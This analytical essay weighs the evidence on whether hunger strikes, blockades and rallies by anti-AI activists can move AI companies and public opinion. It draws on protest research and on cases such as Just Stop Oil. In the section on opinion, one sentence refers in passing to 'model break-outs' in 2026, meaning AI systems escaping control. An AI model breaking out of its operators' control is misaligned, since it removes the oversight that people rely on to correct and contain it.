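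Scanlan and colleagues found that hunger strikes appeal to powerless people with few other political options. They connect the tactic with what the political scientist Gene Sharp called political jiu-jitsu, in which onlookers and even a government's own supporters may turn against it when it uses force on people who don't fight back. Force-feeding a hunger striker in prison can produce this reaction. Anthropic has left the protesters outside its office alone, which gives onlookers much less to be angry about.

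In *Achieving justice by starvation*, a 2014 master's thesis at the University of Bergen, Hagesæter sorted hunger strikes reported in the media into four outcomes: the state made a concession, the striker gave up, the striker died, or somebody ended the strike by force. Coalition governments conceded more readily, and strikers did slightly better in non-democracies. States also learned from earlier strikes how to avoid deaths. Anthropic, too, has an earlier strike to learn from. It ignored Reichstadter for 30 days in 2025 and suffered no obvious harm, so it has little reason to treat Callender differently.

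Both studies are mainly about governments. A fast during a dispute with private companies suggests that the pressure on companies usually has to come from something else. In 1968 Cesar Chavez, who led a union of Californian farm workers, fasted for 25 days during a strike against grape growers. He aimed the fast at his own members, some of whom were losing patience with nonviolence. The fast may have helped to hold the union together, but when the main growers signed contracts in 1970, a national boycott had hurt their sales.

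By 2 December 2026, no hunger striker had won a demand from an AI company, but the record is too short to prove much. Even if such strikes normally succeeded one time in four, there would be about a 42% chance that all three that ended in 2025 would fail. The size of most of the demands is a better reason to expect failure than the number of strikes that have failed so far.

### Stopping the work

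Blockades have a better record against some other industries. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) summarises a 2020 analysis by Temper and colleagues of several hundred cases of resistance to fossil fuel projects around the world. Opponents got 28% of the coal projects cancelled or delayed and 26% of the fracking projects cancelled. They won their demands in 18% of the oil and gas cases. In 39% of the pipeline cases, they stopped or suspended the project or drove away key investors.

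The fund pays for disruptive protest, so it has an interest in reporting good results. Its figures also include campaigns that combined blockades with lawsuits and lobbying, and some projects would have failed anyway when prices fell. Even if the figures greatly overstate the effect of protest, the campaigners did far better than Stop AI, whose blockades have not visibly delayed any model.

A pipeline has to cross particular pieces of land, and its owners need permits and loans. The nearest equivalent in AI is a data centre. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion worth of American data-centre projects that opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Most of these opponents were neighbours who went to planning meetings or to court because they were worried about electricity bills, water and noise. Acting mostly within the law,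 they slowed the industry more than any protester who sat in OpenAI's doorway.

Advocates of civil resistance often cite Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Every campaign had at least 1,000 participants and aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or break away from a country. Chenoweth later observed that hardly any campaign had failed once 3.5% of the population actively participated, which in the United States would be about 12 million people. Chenoweth also found that the success rate had dropped since 2010, to below 34% for nonviolent campaigns.

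These results support Stop AI's ban on violence, but they don't help anyone choose between a blockade and a rally, because both are nonviolent. They also apply poorly to companies. A government falls when soldiers, police and officials stop obeying it, and a large peaceful crowd is likely to include their friends and relatives. Anthropic's researchers could also stop work, but Anthropic, unlike a dictator, has competitors that would continue the same work, and some of the researchers would probably join them.

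### What people think of disruptive protesters

Psychologists have mostly studied reactions to disruption by asking people to read about it. In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments, three of which had plans registered before data collection. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to the psychology website Psyciencia. Participants supported movements that blocked highways or vandalised property less than those that protested more mildly, whether the cause was animal rights, opposition to Trump or opposition to abortion. They thought the extreme actions were immoral and felt less connected to the activists, so they identified less with the movement. The dilemma is that actions that reduce public support can also put pressure on institutions and attract attention.

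James Özden, who worked on protest research at Social Change Lab, objects that these experiments ignore how much attention a protest gets. The notes page *Feinberg et al., 2020* quotes his argument that every participant in the experiments reads about a protest, whereas in real life far more people hear about an extreme one. If 10,000 people hear about a rally and it wins over two in 100 of them, it gains 200 supporters. A blockade that wins over only one in 100 but reaches a million people gains 10,000. But if the blockade puts off one in 100, the same publicity loses 10,000 supporters. Özden's argument can therefore hold if disruption is merely less persuasive than a rally, but not if it drives people away.

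It is less clear whether disruptive protest drives people away from the cause or only from the activists. Nylund and colleagues asked 178 Australian psychology students and 511 British adults to read about climate protests. Some read about a peaceful rally, others about activists who blockaded property and sprayed paint on it. The blockade and paint-spraying hurt the activists' image, but the researchers found no evidence that they reduced support for climate action, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025).

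Studies of real protests have also produced mixed results. Commons Library's *Disruptive protest tactics* lists one study that found stronger environmental attitudes in Britain after Extinction Rebellion's disruption in 2019, and another that found concern about climate change in Germany rose by about 1.2 percentage points after similar protests. But Commons Library's *Making a scene and making sense* cites Fuller and colleagues (2025) as evidence that disruption can reduce support for both the group and its cause. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals*, an evidence review for animal campaigners, found too little research to conclude that protests reliably improve public opinion in the long run.

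All of this applies to blockades much more than to hunger strikes. Feinberg and colleagues defined extreme actions as ones that people see as harmful to others or highly disruptive, and a man who sits in a folding chair and refuses food does not harm others or cause much disruption. Readers may admire him, pity him or think him mad, but they have less reason to think that he has wronged anyone.

### What reporters write about

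Just Stop Oil, a small British group that disrupted roads, sports events and museums from 2022 to 2025, is a good comparison for Stop AI because both relied on a few people willing to be arrested. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) counted newspaper articles and polled the public to see what the group had achieved.

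Just Stop Oil received considerably more newspaper coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth, but the most common subject label on the articles was civil unrest, followed by crime. In April 2022, when the group was new, 19 of the 27 Guardian articles about it clearly stated its demand for an end to new oil and gas licences. In June 2023, only two of 34 did.

Berglund and colleagues asked an unrepresentative sample of 250 people about Just Stop Oil that July. Of these, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. In a separate survey, 16% of the public had a favourable view of it. Concern about climate change stayed high throughout. Opinion moved against a ban on new licences in the summer of 2023 and later moved back, and the researchers put this down mainly to the Conservative government's arguments about energy security. They found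 no discernible effect of the protests on public opinion in either direction.

Just Stop Oil may still have forced politicians to talk about oil and gas licences. The number of articles mentioning oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, just after a surge in coverage of the group. The timing doesn't prove that the protests caused the increase, since the two main parties were also arguing over licences, but the researchers doubt that it was pure coincidence.

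In July 2024 judges sentenced five Just Stop Oil activists to between four and five years in prison. Only 29% of the public supported prison for nonviolent but disruptive protest in general, but a majority approved of the Just Stop Oil sentences when a survey asked about them. Blockaders who become famous and unpopular may therefore get less sympathy in court than an unknown retired teacher would.

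Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the best-known study of how protesters' conduct shapes the news, examined black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Newspapers wrote about civil rights when protesters were peaceful, especially when police or vigilantes attacked them, and about riots and public order when protesters were violent. Blockades count as peaceful by this standard, as sit-ins did. But the police in San Francisco offered Kaufmyn a place on the pavement, which gave reporters little to write about.

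Hunger strikers seem to get their message into headlines more easily than blockaders do. TechSpot's headline about Callender quotes the warning he wants on Anthropic's products, and Davis's headline says he is striking against self-improving AI. Pho's headline on 19 November mentions arrests and the stock market listing, but not what the protesters wanted. Three headlines are a tiny sample, though. Just Stop Oil's early coverage was also good, so a tenth AI hunger strike might get far less explanation than the first few.

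### Rallies as the alternative

Anyone deciding whether to block a door also needs to know what a lawful rally would achieve. Researchers have estimated this by comparing places where it rained on the day of a protest with places where it didn't. Rain keeps people at home and falls regardless of a county's politics, so the comparison is a bit like an experiment.

*Do protests work?*, a review by Michael Dickens, examines five studies of this kind. In the best known, rain on the day of the conservative Tea Party protests in 2009 reduced the later Republican vote by about 1% of the local population. The protests seem to have brought out more Republican voters without changing many minds. A similar study found that counties with good weather on the first Earth Day in 1970 had fewer birth defects a decade later, presumably because the demonstrations led to less pollution. Dickens also reports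 that, in Wasow's analysis, violent protests in the 1960s reduced the Democrats' share of the white vote by about 5.6 percentage points.

Dickens is 90% confident that protests work in some circumstances. When he combined three studies of peaceful protests, he found an average gain of about 1.6 percentage points in votes or a similar measure. The gain halved when he added hypothetical studies that found no effect, to allow for real ones that may have gone unpublished. He left out a study of Black Lives Matter because rain in the weeks before the protests predicted votes nearly as well as rain during them. He discloses that he has given money to PauseAI's American branch and would prefer to find that protests work.

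All five studies cover huge national protests in the United States, so they are good evidence about the effects of the kind of crowd Irreplaceable hopes to gather, weaker evidence about a rally of 100 people, and hardly any evidence about a hunger strike.

### How unpopular activists can help moderate ones

The radical flank effect is the change, good or bad, that a movement's radical wing causes in support for its moderate wing. It may be the best argument for blockades, because they could increase support for moderates even if nobody likes the people who carry them out. People who read about activists chaining doors shut may decide that a group with a petition is reasonable by comparison, or that everyone in the movement is irrational.

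*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants. In the first, some participants read about an animal rights group that held peaceful marches, while others read that the group blocked offices and had poured the blood and entrails of slaughtered animals over streets and delivery trucks. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which demonstrated peacefully outside factory farms. Participants who had read about the radical tactics liked the first group less than the other participants did, but they liked the second group slightly more, because it looked less radical by comparison and they identified with it more.

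The second experiment, about climate change, had the same result. Average support for the moderate group was 73 out of 100 among people who had read about activists damaging property and throwing stones at employees' cars, and 69 among those who had read about peaceful marches. The effect was small in both experiments. If one reader of each description were picked at random, the one who had read about the radicals would support the moderates more strongly only about 54% of the time.

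Only radical tactics had this effect, not radical demands. Stop AI's blockades might therefore make PauseAI's demand for a pause look modest, but its demand for a permanent ban would do little. However, the tactics in these experiments were far harsher than anything Stop AI does, and a hunger strike might be too mild to create any contrast. Participants also read about the two groups one after the other, which Simpson and colleagues admit makes a contrast more likely. In ordinary life, people may hear about the two groups weeks apart, and the movement's opponents will do their best to make people confuse one with the other.

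Social Change Lab looked for the effect outside the laboratory by surveying 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London, for a week in November 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. But a United Nations climate summit took place at the same time, so people who followed the news more closely that fortnight might have noticed Just Stop Oil and warmed to Friends of the Earth without one causing the other.

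Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with more support for climate policies. There was a weak trend for people who had liked Friends of the Earth least to become slightly more hostile to those policies. Earlier Social Change Lab surveys, during protests in April 2022, had found no loss of support for climate policies. Moderate groups may therefore have gained some supporters without getting closer to the laws they wanted.

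The experiments don't all agree. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch and colleagues, 2024) found that a violent flank raised support for peaceful campaigners in a dispute over university catering. *Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) repeated part of that experiment with 127 Americans and found practically no difference. That sample should have been big enough to detect an effect as large as the original, but it was much too small to detect the modest effect that Simpson and colleagues reported. Detecting that would take about 1,600 people.

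According to Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen concluded that a movement's radical flank can help or hurt its moderates and only occasionally makes no difference. Violence makes harm to moderates more likely, and PauseAI's American branch complained of such harm after the firebombing of Altman's house.

Moderate activists can gain support by actively distancing themselves from radicals, as moderate climate activists did in *They're going too far*, a preregistered experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults. PauseAI already does this through its rule against lawbreaking. Blockaders would therefore be going to jail partly for the benefit of moderates who publicly disapprove of them.

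### Opinion on AI

The AI protesters have an advantage that many movements lack, because most people already agree with much of what they say. In a Gallup survey in the spring of 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published that October, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for that position, so the Gallup figure is more trustworthy, though it is about a milder policy. Both polls predate the model break-outs and resignations of 2026.

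Wiblin points out that many of those who agree don't care very much. An AI protester may therefore only need to remind people of an opinion they already hold. Just Stop Oil got people talking about licences without persuading anyone, which could be a useful result for a movement that already has a majority, though it is a poor one for a movement that doesn't.

The case was stronger in September 2025 than in December 2026. When Reichstadter first sat down outside Anthropic, far fewer people were discussing extinction, so a few articles could noticeably widen the discussion. By the time Callender arrived, Coxon's resignation had already widened it far more.

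The coverage of the AI strikes shows that reporters were interested, but not whether readers changed their minds. A survey like the M25 one could show this, if somebody asked the same few thousand people about AI before and after a planned blockade. The effect of a hunger strike would be harder to measure, because a national survey will miss a change among the few people who hear about the strike.

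### Recruiting

Hunger strikes have recruited a few new hunger strikers, such as Trazzi and Sky Parker. People usually join risky protests through others who are already involved. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied the Freedom Summer of 1964, when students, most of them white, went to Mississippi to register black voters. He compared 720 volunteers who went with 239 who were accepted but dropped out. Both groups believed strongly in the cause, but those who went belonged to more political organisations and had closer ties to other volunteers.

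If McAdam's finding holds for AI, Callender is unlikely to recruit strangers who read about him but might recruit friends who visit him. Friendship can keep a small group going for years, but it makes rapid growth difficult. After nearly two years of blockades, only about 20 Stop AI members came to the group's press conference in June 2026.

The lawful wing has grown much faster, but mostly for other reasons, such as Coxon's resignation. Drastic tactics may have helped a little. In a climate experiment by Simpson and colleagues, people who had read about radical tactics were slightly more willing to sign a petition or attend an event for the moderate group. But the experiment measured only stated intentions, and people say they will attend far more events than they do.

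### The conditions at the AI companies

The research and the earlier cases suggest that a drastic protest is more likely to succeed when its target can grant the demand. Callender's product warning is such a demand, as was Reichstadter's request for a meeting. Stop AI's permanent international ban isn't, because no company could deliver it. The demand also needs to be simple. Only about 7% of people in Berglund's survey could describe Just Stop Oil's single demand, so few will remember a list of eight conditions.

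A protest is also more likely to work if its target needs the public's goodwill. Anthropic is more vulnerable than Google because it has a reputation for safety to lose and now has public shareholders. But much of its revenue comes from businesses, which are less likely than consumers to stop buying over a hunger strike. Elected politicians need goodwill most, but Governor Newsom leaves office in January 2027 and can't run for governor again.

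Sympathetic staff are the condition that Anthropic meets best, but they weren't enough to get Reichstadter a meeting in 2025. The regimes that Chenoweth and Stephan studied fell when insiders went beyond private agreement with protesters and stopped cooperating. Hunger strikers haven't yet shown that they can get sympathetic employees to walk out, or even to sign a public petition.

A radical flank can help only if people have an organised moderate wing to support instead. The AI safety movement's moderate wing was still small in September 2025, but by July 2026 it could bring hundreds of people onto the streets of San Francisco, as Hunter reported. The public must also have heard of both wings, because someone who has never heard of Stop AI can't find PauseAI moderate by comparison. Just Stop Oil didn't have this problem, since nearly everyone in Britain knew of it.

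The hardest condition for the AI protesters to meet is that other companies must not take over when one gives in. Campaigners against caged hens didn't have this problem. After McDonald's promised in 2015 to switch to cage-free eggs in the United States and Canada, many other food companies made similar promises, since none of them lost much by following. If an AI company stopped training, its rivals would have more reason to hire its researchers than to copy it. Trazzi designed his demand to get around this problem, but DeepMind still didn't make the promise he asked for.
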